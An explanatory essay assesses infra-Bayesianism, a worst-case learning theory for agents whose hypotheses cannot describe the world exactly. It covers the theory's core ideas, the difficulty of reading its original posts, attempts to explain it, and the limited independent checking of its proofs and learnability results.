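# How researchers judge infra-Bayesianism

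## What infra-Bayesianism claims to do

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot include an exact description of the world among their hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, and the agent judges each plan by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published the first posts on the theory in August 2020. Kosoy works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and wants the theory to be part of a foundation for proofs about how advanced AI systems will behave. People who are not mathematicians therefore have to decide what it is worth.

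### A world that is not on the list

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each one a probability. Each observation shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it. If the prior gave the true environment any probability above zero, the learner's forecasts eventually match what happens, at least along the course of action it keeps following. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses the standard terms "grain of truth" for this condition and "realizable" for a situation in which it holds. In a non-realizable situation, the true environment is missing from the list, and this convergence theorem no longer applies.

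Gelb's coin examples show that the damage varies a good deal. A learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation the list allows. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs of doubling length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After the four heads, the learner gives the next head a probability of 6/9, and eight tails follow. After the run of sixteen heads, the probability is 22/33, again two thirds, and thirty-two tails follow. However much data it sees, the learner ends every run favouring the side that is about to stop coming up, and each mistake takes longer to correct than the one before.

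Something similar can happen to a learner's actions. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, considers a learner whose hypotheses are all "bandits", environments in which the odds of each observation depend only on the latest action. Its policy is to play an inferior action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. A bandit is unlikely to produce this pattern for long, so the policy loses almost nothing under any of the learner's hypotheses. But if the observations really do alternate forever, the learner always plays the inferior action. Matolcsi finds the example contrived, since it's unclear why a learner would end up with such a policy, but it shows that performing well on every hypothesis doesn't guarantee performing well in environments outside them.

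Kosoy argued in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a longer list of hypotheses would not solve this problem, because an agent cannot hold a perfect model of a world that contains the agent. One reason is a paradox, since an agent that predicted its own next move could do the opposite. The other is that the agent has to compute with all its hypotheses at once, so each of them must be simpler to compute than the agent is.

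A commenter under Gelb's post doubted the strength of this second reason. The commenter's example used two functions on networks of points. One gives the size of the largest group in which every point connects to every other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections. No efficient method is known for computing either in general, but a learner that can choose its own test cases can tell them apart by submitting one network in which every point connects to every other. The first function returns the number of points, and the second returns 1. A learner can therefore identify a hypothesis that it could not feasibly simulate. The reply in the thread was that this is true but mostly immaterial, because it is extremely implausible that anyone could find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description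 of the universe. That seems right for an agent acting in the real world, though it is a judgement of plausibility and has not been proved.

### Laws, credal sets and Murphy

Kosoy and Appel respond by setting a weaker goal. An agent that cannot learn the whole environment may still learn some property of it. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, gives the example of a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. In the version used here, every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything.

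The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that make the even bits 1 with certainty. In some of them the odd bits are coin flips, in others they encode the digits of pi, and in others no computer could generate them. The set is convex, because a mixture of any two members also makes the even bits 1, and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. A closed convex set of distributions is called a credal set, a concept Kosoy and Appel took from the older field of imprecise probability. With only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval, such as a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.45. Requiring convexity doesn't change any decisions, because the average of two losses is never greater than the larger one.

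Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't stay Bayesian and average over the set. Kosoy replied that any average commits the agent to definite probabilities for the odd bits, about which it knows nothing. Averaging evenly over all bit patterns, for instance, produces a firm belief that the odd bits are fair coin flips. With a credal set, the agent assigns no probabilities to the odd bits, which is called Knightian uncertainty.

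An agent also acts, so its hypotheses have to cover what follows from its actions. A law does this by assigning each policy (a complete plan of what to do after each possible history) a credal set over the histories that might result. The early posts called laws "belief functions". A policy is evaluated under a law by supposing that an imaginary adversary, Murphy, knows the whole policy and picks the most harmful behaviour the law permits. Murphy plans over the agent's entire life and may hold back for a while to teach it a wrong lesson. The result is a lower bound on how well the policy does, because a real environment that fits the law can do the agent no more harm than Murphy would.

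The results in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Matolcsi points to, imply that an idealised Bayesian predictor can also learn the even-bits law. This predictor, Solomonoff induction, weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity, and it comes to expect a 1 on every even bit, whatever the odd bits do. The even-bits example therefore doesn't show that Bayesians are unable to learn such a rule. But Solomonoff induction is itself uncomputable, and Matolcsi knew of no answer for the case in which the even bits are flips of a biased coin. An infra-Bayesian agent can simply have the even-bits law as one of its hypotheses.

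In the standard set-up, the agent holds an ordinary prior over laws, so it weighs the laws by probability and assumes the worst case within each. The full theory replaces credal sets with infradistributions, which carry extra information that the agent needs to update consistently.

### Regret and learnability

Learning theorists score a policy by its regret. In an ordinary environment μ, the regret of a policy π is its expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any policy could achieve there:

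regret(π, μ) = loss(π, μ) − min over all π′ of loss(π′, μ)

It measures how much the agent loses by not knowing from the start which environment it is in. For a law Λ the definition keeps its shape, with the worst case in place of the expectation:

regret(π, Λ) = worst-case loss(π, Λ) − min over all π′ of worst-case loss(π′, Λ)

An ordinary environment is a law that leaves Murphy no choice, so the second definition contains the first.

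Suppose the agent must guess each bit under the even-bits law, with a loss of 1 for each wrong guess. Murphy sets each odd bit after seeing the guess and always makes that guess wrong. The best policy guesses 1 on the even bits and has a worst-case loss of 1/2 per bit. A policy that always guesses 0 has a worst-case loss of 1 per bit, so its regret is 1/2 per bit. An agent that makes ten mistakes on even bits before it learns to guess 1 there has a regret per bit of 10/1,000 over a thousand bits and 10/100,000 over a hundred thousand. Regret is measured against the best guarantee the law allows, so an agent with zero regret may still miss an easy pattern in the odd bits.

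The last agent's regret shrinks towards zero over time. A class of hypotheses is learnable if one learning procedure drives regret to zero on every hypothesis in the class as the time horizon grows. The formal definition uses a discount rate γ, which gives later losses less weight. As γ approaches 1, the agent cares about an ever longer future and has more time to explore. The procedure may use a different policy for each value of γ.

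Some classes fail this test for every learner. Gelb's companion post, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), explains an example that originated with Marcus Hutter. In one environment, a first step to the left leads to heaven, with no loss ever after, and a first step to the right leads to hell, with a loss of 1 at every turn. A second environment swaps the two. An agent that goes left with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in the first and p in the second, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them, however long it runs. A trap is an action whose harm can never be undone. Infra-Bayesianism has no special remedy for traps, and its learnability results concern classes without them.

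### One choice in numbers

A single decision illustrates the difference from Bayesian practice. In this example, an agent knows only that action A leads to a bad outcome with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and that action B does so with a probability between 0 and 0.6.

A Bayesian needs a single probability of a bad outcome for each action. Spreading belief evenly over each interval gives 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B, so the Bayesian picks B. The infra-Bayesian rule compares the upper ends of the intervals, 0.4 and 0.6, and picks A. If the even spread matches how such cases turn out, the infra-Bayesian agent gets a bad outcome 35% of the time and the Bayesian 30%. But the infra-Bayesian agent's risk can never exceed 40%, while the Bayesian's can reach 60%.

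Both calculations are correct, but the Bayesian has added an assumption that the intervals don't contain. A different assumption, such as that B's probability is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, would give 0.45 for B and reverse the choice. The infra-Bayesian agent also makes such assumptions, since it has a prior over laws. For example, it might consider a second law equally likely, under which B's probability is at most 0.1 and A's interval is unchanged. B would then score 0.35, the average of 0.6 and 0.1, against 0.4 for A, and the agent would switch to B.

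Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implemented choices of this kind in code. In one test, the first of two slot-machine arms pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average payout of at least 0.4. It beat the classical agents on worst-case regret, but this was a rather easy win because those agents began certain of one extreme corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues concede that a classical agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

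Their second test is more informative because it measures how much the agent loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and in "risky" worlds the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves the probability of being in a risky world unspecified. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its median regret (measured against a policy that knows the true world) was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent had a median regret of 609.6. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. How attractive this trade-off looks depends heavily on the size of the catastrophic loss, which the experimenters chose.

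Worst-case reasoning is easier to justify when something in the environment can outthink the agent. In Gelb's example, a predictor called Omega asks a bettor, Bob, one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega knows the answers and how Bob will bet, and chooses which question to ask. Bob wins $1.10 if he is right, loses $1 if he is wrong, and may decline. The offer looks favourable to a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer. But Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can choose one that he gets wrong, so he loses about 47 cents a round on average. He could protect himself only by supposing some odd causal link between his bets and the answers. Ingrid, his infra-Bayesian counterpart, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Whatever bets she considers, her credal set contains a distribution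 under which they lose money, so she declines and loses nothing.

### The programme behind the theory

The 2020 sequence came out of five months of joint work. Appel had planned to write up Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models" in one short piece, but found that the mathematics didn't quite work. Kosoy then found a more general structure that did. By their own account, Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel typed everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches. Sets of probabilities were already familiar in mathematical economics, and Kosoy told AXRP that the main novelty was connecting them to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards.

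Infra-Bayesianism is part of a wider plan, the learning-theoretic agenda, and Kosoy complains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that people often confuse the two. The agenda's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Although the theory is unfinished, the same post describes a hypothetical alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, meant to learn a user's values and act on them. The agenda starts from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs all computable environments by simplicity and maximises expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains another AIXI. Kosoy lists this problem, non-realizability, as one of several defects, along with limited computing power, traps, and goals that concern things the agent never observes. Kosoy expects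 the eventual proofs to work roughly like those in cryptography, where a provably secure protocol can still fail if a user's password is a birthday. A proof would not by itself make an AI system safe, but it would reduce the question to whether the proof's assumptions hold in the real machine.

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy claimed that the theory does more than repair learning. An agent cannot predict something in its environment that can predict the agent, so Kosoy counts the well-known puzzles about predictors, and the problems of agents that reason about themselves, as cases of non-realizability.

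Anyone deciding whether to study, fund or build on this work therefore faces several separate questions. Can an outsider read and check the mathematics? What do the theorems guarantee, and for which classes of laws? Would another approach give comparable guarantees with simpler mathematics? Does the theory settle the puzzles about prediction and self-reference that Kosoy says it settles? Even if it does, a theory of ideal agents might have little to do with the neural networks that companies train. Very few people work on the theory, so it is also unclear whether they can finish it.

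## Whether the theory can be read and checked

Many people have started reading the original posts on infra-Bayesianism and given up partway. The basic idea, judging a plan by its worst case over a credal set, takes only a page to explain, but the mathematics becomes hard when the agent has to revise its beliefs after an observation.

### What an infradistribution adds to a credal set

A Bayesian updates a single distribution. The obvious way to update a credal set is to update each distribution separately and collect the results into a new set. Appel and Kosoy show with a coin game that this loses information the agent needs.

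The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In the first, COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the flip, the agent can compare complete plans. It should clearly say "tails" when the coin comes up tails, which helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves the question of what to say when the coin comes up heads:

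| If the coin comes up heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees 0.5. Suppose the coin comes up heads, and the agent updates each environment separately. Heads had probability 1/2 in both, so both stay in the set. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. It remains even if the agent can randomise, because the best plan would then be to say "tails" with probability 3/4 after heads, while the updated agent would say each with probability 1/2.

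The update drops what the agent stood to earn if the coin had come up tails, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent adds these amounts to half of what it can earn now (heads had a probability of 1/2), it gets back the figures in the table and sticks to its plan.

Each member of the set therefore also needs a constant for the expected reward in the branches that didn't happen and a weight for the probability that member gave the observation. Without the weight, a distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.01 would count as much after the update as one that gave it 0.9.

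A measure is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, so the weight and the distribution combine into one measure m. Each member becomes a pair (m, b), where b is the constant, and the agent values a reward function f at

value(f) = min over all (m, b) in the set of [m(f) + b]

Here m(f) is each outcome's reward times its size under m, summed over all outcomes. If every b is 0 and every m totals 1, this is the ordinary worst case over a credal set. An infradistribution is a set of such pairs that meets a list of conditions, such as containing its own boundary. The 2020 posts also allow m to take negative values if b is large enough to offset them, but these values appear only in intermediate steps.

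So far this is arithmetic, but the posts need more advanced mathematics because an agent's history may have no end. Measures over infinitely many possible histories form a space with infinitely many dimensions. Working with them requires functional analysis, which extends linear algebra to such spaces. Adam Shimi, who wrote a long guide to the sequence in January 2021, pointed out that the finite case is much easier. If histories stop at a fixed length and there are n possible outcomes, a measure is a list of n numbers and a pair (m, b) is a list of n + 1, so the reader can use ordinary geometry.

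Some readers probably don't need the general version of the theory. In a comment under Abram Demski's *Job Offering: Help Communicate Infrabayesianism* (2022), one of the theory's two authors wrote that a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler had already given the correct update rule in a different but equivalent form. The same author wasn't sure that the theory's guarantees needed an update rule. Good learning algorithms seemed more important to this author, and the first work on them pointed to a class of infradistributions even narrower than credal sets. A reader who only wants to judge the learning results can therefore put off much of the hardest material.

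This doesn't hold for infra-Bayesian physicalism, the extension in which the agent reasons about which computations the physical world is running. Matolcsi found it very complicated even compared with the rest of the theory, and he struggled to calculate even the simplest toy example. Its standard building blocks include probability distributions over convex sets of probability distributions, which range over sets of sets of computations.

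### What happened to people who tried

Shimi thought Kosoy and Appel were very good at giving an intuition for each idea. He attributed the posts' difficulty to the complexity of the theory and to links with earlier research that the posts left unstated or mentioned only in passing. He also said he didn't know enough measure theory and functional analysis to follow everything without going back and forth between some twenty Wikipedia pages.

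Readers with plenty of background knowledge struggled too, so a lack of it doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Demski co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, a well-known account of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about. He thought the theory very promising, but after working carefully through the first three posts and returning to his notes more than once, he still didn't feel fluent enough to use the concepts in his own work. Several people had told him that they "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience.

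Matolcsi had a background in pure mathematics. He spent three months studying the theory during a fellowship at SERI MATS, a programme in which newcomers to AI safety work under an experienced mentor, in his case Kosoy. In February 2023, near the end of the fellowship, he wrote that he had not come close to understanding the theory in real detail. He also reported Kosoy's remark that only three people in the world fully understood the original sequence. Two of them were presumably Kosoy and Appel. The only suggestion in the comments under his review is that the third might by then be Matolcsi himself.

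The remark is second-hand and a few years old, and it concerned full understanding of the 2020 sequence. Many more people can follow the part of the theory that uses credal sets. Still, the remark is hard to dismiss, because a mathematician with regular access to the inventor reported much the same about himself. Matolcsi also described another effect of the difficulty. When he first saw the problem statements followed by a long, imposing series of formulas, he assumed that the formalism solved a large part of the problems. He later found mostly definitions, theory-building and conjectures, with surprisingly few results. A reader who can't follow the mathematics is likely to make the same assumption and has no easy way to correct it.

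Some idea of the cost comes from LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index page on the forum where the authors published the theory. It gives an estimated reading time and a comment count for each post. For the 2020 posts the figures are:

| Posts from 2020 | Estimated reading time | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the sequence | 14 minutes | 62 |
| Basic Inframeasure Theory | 29 minutes | 20 |
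| Belief Functions and Decision Theory | 39 minutes | 7 |
| Less Basic Inframeasure Theory | 61 minutes | 1 |
| Five posts of proofs | 153 minutes | 0 |

The reading times total just under five hours, which is far too short for original mathematics. A team that later made a video course on the theory worked for about 400 hours between them before starting on the videos, much of it working through and rewriting a set of exercises. The comment counts are probably more informative than the reading times, and they show that discussion stopped almost completely as the posts became more technical.

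### Attempts to make it easier

In March 2022 Demski made the first organised attempt to fix this, advertising for someone who could fully understand the mathematics (mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis) and explain it from the ground up, possibly with a textbook and exercises. Some replies show how hard it would be to recruit such a person. A mathematician who had once been excited about rigorous alignment work wrote that, to someone who didn't already know what the theory was about, it wasn't clear that it was worth the time. Another commenter guessed that a few explanatory tasks of 100 hours each might cost $50,000 to $100,000. Someone later asked whether the advert had led to a hire who then produced anything, and was told "Yes" with no further detail.

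One of the theory's developers was writing a "living textbook" that would be revised as the theory changed, and later directed readers to a set of exercises from which they could reinvent a good part of the theory. The exercises varied in difficulty, and hardly anyone had worked through all of them and reported back. The first part came out in September 2022, and the LessWrong index lists no second part.

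The video course followed in the same month. Its makers, whom Appel mentored on a summer fellowship, spent about another 320 hours writing, filming and editing it. The first four videos cover preliminaries so that viewers don't need to stop and look things up. Kosoy checked parts five to eight for accuracy. The course gives a broad overview and is far less technical than the exercises. Its makers warned that the video on Kosoy's alignment proposal would probably be out of date in places by the time anyone watched it.

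John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagreed with Shimi about why the theory is hard to read. In *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023), he complained that the work was written in "unnecessarily-abstract language" and rederived a lot of game theory without mentioning it. He interpreted an infra-Bayesian agent as an ordinary Bayesian that pictures itself in a two-player game against an adversary whose gains are its losses. In his interpretation, credal sets are convex because the adversary can randomise between its options. He offered $500 for a translation of the main definitions and results into these terms, and other people added $980.

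Nobody produced the translation into the language of game theory that the contest asked for. Wentworth reported in *Result of the Bounty/Contest to Explain Infra-Bayes in the Language of Game Theory* (2023) that he gave 75 per cent of the money to Matolcsi for *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*. He called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and the only introduction that put things in a substantially different way from the original. It contains no mathematics, so readers can learn from it what the theory is meant to do but can't use it to check a claim.

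The outcome doesn't show that Wentworth was wrong. A commenter on the contest recalled Kosoy saying in person that the game-theoretic view basically works, and that a result somewhere proved the equivalence. The coin game suggests where a translation into game theory would need care. Murphy, the imagined adversary, chooses one environment before the flip and can't change it afterward. An agent that updates each environment separately reasons as though Murphy could choose again after the coin lands. The translation would therefore still need the weights and constants in some form, even if it presented them as bookkeeping in a game.

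Other people wrote distillations, or easier accounts of existing research. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), by a blogger who signs as Jan, applies the update equation to a concrete infradistribution. Jan found that updates become extremely sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about outcomes that its earlier observations made unlikely. *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023) is written at the level of a high-school probability class and includes simple exercises. Its author posted it "80%-baked", with an unfinished answer sheet and a warning about possible mistakes.

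In August 2023 a writer named Lorxus posted a more ambitious rewrite, with about 12,000 words and a lot of mathematics. One commenter replied that nobody would start reading it without first knowing what the theory promised, and asked for a single page. Lorxus was also urged in a further comment to explain the theory in the plainest possible words. Lorxus offered a short piece on the motivation instead, doubting that a plain-words version still made sense now that the foundations had "been changed a bunch". Several of these explanations became outdated sooner because the theory was still changing.

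From 2024 the emphasis moved to teaching prospective researchers. Kosoy recorded a series of talks for that winter's MATS scholars and released them in October 2024 as *Video Lectures on the Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, with an apology for the sound quality. They leave out physicalism. A course the following year began with more basic material. *Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course* (2025) describes six weeks of lectures, discussion and problems, at four hours a week, for students at the level of a university mathematics major. The teacher was Gergely Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years. The 24 hours would cover only the first part of the material leading to infra-Bayesianism.

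The best text for learning the theory is now Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part sequence published between May and December 2025. The first two parts cover the motivation and ordinary reinforcement learning. Part three introduces credal sets, the worst-case decision rule, regret and learnability. Part four applies them to environments that move between states, where a credal set covers the possible next states. Only part five goes beyond credal sets to more general objects, which Gelb needs for puzzles about predictors. By LessWrong's estimate, the five parts take 79 minutes to read, and four separate posts of proofs take another 24.

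This order suits an assessor because it leaves the objects that earlier readers got stuck on until the end, after most of the learning theory. In a note at the top of their 2020 introduction, Kosoy and Appel say they no longer recommend that sequence as a way into the subject, because its notation is obsolete and they hadn't designed it for teaching. They refer readers to Gelb instead. According to the note, the old posts contain some results not covered anywhere else, so anyone who wants to check those results still has to read the version that so many people abandoned.

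### Who has checked the proofs

There is much less public evidence of people finding mistakes in the proofs than of people explaining the theorems, which is easier. On LessWrong, there are no comments on the five proof posts from 2020, the two that accompany the 2021 article on physicalism, or Gelb's four. Some people may have read them without commenting, since readers who find nothing wrong rarely write to say so. Alex Mennen also commented privately on drafts of the 2020 posts to make them easier to follow, and the authors planned a group read-through on a chat server. But none of this is a record of an independent mathematician going through the proofs line by line.

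Some parts of the theory have better support than others. The update rule agrees with one that economists published decades earlier. The treatment of credal sets draws on an established field, and Gelb has since rewritten its basic results with proofs. Aryal and colleagues' code for their slot-machine experiments shows that the decision rule behaves as described in small cases, although experiments can't prove a general theorem. The advanced results of the 2020 posts and the physicalist extension have much less support, so for now outsiders mostly have to trust that the authors were careful.

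The people best able to catch errors in infra-Bayesian work tend to be close to the researchers who produce it. In a comment under Matolcsi's review, Kosoy described how a physicalist agent would handle a puzzle about a predictor, then corrected the account after Marcus Ogren noticed that it misrepresented the theory. Ogren, who has published work on physicalism, is Kosoy's spouse. The correction shows that even the theory's inventor can misstate its implications, and an ordinary reader of the first version would have had little chance of noticing the error.

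At least one person has tried to attract outside scrutiny. In *Infrabayesianism*, Morgan Rogers (2022) passed Demski's advert on to a chat server for category theorists, who study mathematical structures at a very abstract level. Rogers had no stake in the theory but thought they might "identify any flaws in the abstractions". The archived thread contains no reply.

More recent results have appeared in research papers, including one by Kosoy on bandits in 2024 and one on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory in 2025. Specialists in learning theory can evaluate papers more easily than a chain of forum posts. But papers can be posted online without being refereed, so a funder should ask whether a journal or conference has accepted each one and whether the referees worked through the proofs. The funder could also reasonably ask the authors for a list of known errors in the 2020 posts.

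Reputation is a poor substitute for this kind of checking, because people who haven't read the proofs can easily repeat both praise and doubts. In a LessWrong review of the 2020 introduction, one reader named the sequence as a favourite among that year's work on the foundations of agency, but admitted to saying so "without actually understanding it". A contributor to Wentworth's prize reported hearing from someone who had looked closely at the theory that it might not be very insightful, but didn't name the person or give an argument.

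In 2022 a forum user asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether he had kept up with Kosoy's work and understood it well enough to comment. Yudkowsky had often called other people's research unpromising, and Kosoy claimed to have a concrete path to a theory of rational agents, which Yudkowsky seemed to think was far off. The user explained that very few people could evaluate the claim directly. No reply from Yudkowsky is known, but this doesn't necessarily reflect a judgement of the theory, which he may not have studied.

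### What to read in a day, a week or a month

An assessor with one day should begin with Matolcsi's non-technical explanation (about nine minutes), then read the transcript of Kosoy's 2021 interview on AXRP (about 36 minutes). Gelb's first two parts (27 minutes) add the definitions of regret and learnability. Matolcsi's critical review (29 minutes) should come next, because he tried hard to use the theory. The assessor should spend the rest of the day redoing the coin game on paper with different rewards. This is enough to understand the arguments about the programme and to tell whether an expert's answer addresses the question, but not to check a proof.

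With a week, the assessor can read Gelb's third and fourth parts and work through the proofs. Part three matters most, since it contains the definitions behind the theory's main guarantees. The assessor can leave part five for later unless the puzzles about predictors are important to the decision. The assessor can then pick one theorem from the 2024 or 2025 paper and write down its assumptions and conclusion in plain words. This work requires graduate-level mathematics. A funder without that background would do better to pay a specialist in learning theory who hasn't worked with Kosoy to spend the week on it.

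A month leaves time to learn the background properly. Kosoy's post *Lectures on Statistical Learning Theory for Alignment* (2025), meant for people who need to catch up before doing research, links to recordings, notes and homework from a series that Szucs organised with Alex Flint. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* adds *Embedded Agency*, earlier work on decision theory and, as optional extras, *Logical Induction* and Kosoy's 2017 paper on incomplete models, a forerunner of infra-Bayesianism. Someone thinking of joining the programme could also follow Matolcsi's advice and spend the first week or two attacking one of its problems without the formalism. He regretted not doing this himself, and thought it would have helped him understand better why the theory looks the way it does.

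The second half of the month can go to the 2020 posts. It makes sense to choose one result that later work depends on, trace its proof back to the definitions, and write to the authors about any unclear step. Trying to read everything would probably fail, given how far Matolcsi got in three months, and physicalism in particular needs its own block of time.

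## What has been proved and how much it guarantees

Kosoy, Appel and others have proved that infra-Bayesian agents can learn several broad classes of laws and, for some of these classes, how quickly. These theorems matter because an environment can satisfy a law even if none of the agent's hypotheses describes that environment exactly. If the agent has low regret on a law, its loss in any environment that satisfies the law is at most slightly above the lowest loss that any policy can guarantee under that law. How useful this is depends on how low that guaranteed loss is and how long the agent takes to get close to it.

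### Which classes an agent can learn

The simplest class consists of infra-bandits. An infra-bandit assigns each action a credal set over that round's observation, and the set stays the same whatever happened before. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi gives an example with two actions. Under X, observation 1 has a probability between 17 and 31 per cent. Under Y, observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. If observation 1 is very costly, the agent should play X, because Y lets Murphy produce observation 1 every time. (Observations 2 and 3 would then both have a probability of zero, so they would still be equally likely.)

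Every class of infra-bandits is learnable, provided the agent has finitely many actions. The proof first shows that a learner only has to handle finitely many laws at a time, since it can add more as its horizon grows. For a finite class, the learner plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, but keeps trying the others at a rate that falls towards zero and never reaches it.

Murphy can mislead this learner, but the mistakes do little harm. Take the earlier choice between two risky actions, where A's average loss is at most 0.4 a round and B's is at most 0.6. Murphy might give B no loss for 1,000 rounds and then a loss of 0.6 every round. If A's trials have averaged the full 0.4, the agent stays with B for another 2,000 rounds, until B's average also reaches 0.4. The agent has then made the wrong choice 2,000 times in a row, but its average loss over all 3,000 rounds is only 0.4.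 In general, the agent stops favouring any action whose average loss rises above A's, and A's average can't stay above 0.4. Exploratory moves become too rare to affect the agent's long-run average loss, so that is also at most 0.4.

This procedure only records losses and doesn't use the list of laws, so an agent with a handful of actions can get the infra-Bayesian guarantee without any infra-Bayesian methods. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note that with finitely many actions the problem reduces to "adversarial bandits", a standard problem in which an opponent can change the rewards every round. Exp3, a well-known algorithm for that problem, already has low regret and runs quickly.

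Kosoy also proved a learnability theorem for environments with memory. It covers laws described by finite-state infra-POMDPs (POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov decision process"), in which the world is always in one of finitely many states. The current state and the agent's action determine a credal set for the next state, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. Any class of these laws is learnable if every law in it is built from ordinary credal sets, without the extra weights and constants of an infradistribution, and is "communicating", which means that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does.

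The communicating condition excludes traps, and it is a strong assumption. An agent that can break something it can't replace doesn't satisfy it.

Learnability also implies only that regret per round eventually approaches zero, without limiting how long that takes. If an agent can list the laws in a learnable class, it can in principle learn the class by giving every law some prior probability and choosing the policy with the lowest average worst-case loss. Finding that policy usually takes far too much computation.

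### How fast, and at what computational cost

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives rates for problems with infinitely many actions. It was a master's thesis at the Hebrew University, supervised by the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz. In one example, an algorithm sets a small city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they divide them between the beach and the cinema for reasons nobody can model, possibly including the light settings.

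Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each setting has stable results. Adversarial bandit theory allows unstable results. With infinitely many settings, though, it needs the results to vary in a regular way from one setting to the next, but drivers might change their plans abruptly when a red light passes some threshold. An infra-Bayesian law can fix the total number of trips and leave their division to Murphy.

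Over N rounds, the thesis's algorithm has an expected regret of order

R · (1/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N

if we leave out logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with N. Because total regret grows as √N, regret per round shrinks as 1/√N, and a hundred times as many rounds reduce it to a tenth. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent equations in each law. R is large when the equations are much more sensitive in some directions than in others. S lies between 0 and 1, and approaches zero when a law's equations only just graze the set of possible outcomes.

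Kosoy also proved lower bounds, which show that D_Z, R and S affect how hard the problem is and aren't just by-products of the proof. It is an open question whether D_W has to appear.

The algorithm is optimistic in choosing among laws and pessimistic about outcomes within each law. It keeps a set of laws that fit the data so far and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It then plays that law's best action until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the set. At that point it discards the laws that no longer fit and picks again from the rest.

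The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- A law restricts only the expected outcome. This is milder than it sounds, because one can add further quantities, such as the square of the reward, to the outcome.
- The restrictions are equations, so a law can fix the total number of trips but can't merely cap it.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
- A fixed number of parameters describes each hypothesis, and the equations are linear in those parameters.

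The second assumption limits the guarantee the most. In one of the thesis's lower bounds, the laws come ever closer to being inequalities, and regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space of actions. The exponent is 1/2 when D is 5 and 0.9 when D is 21. If it were 1, regret per round would never shrink, and the agent would learn nothing useful.

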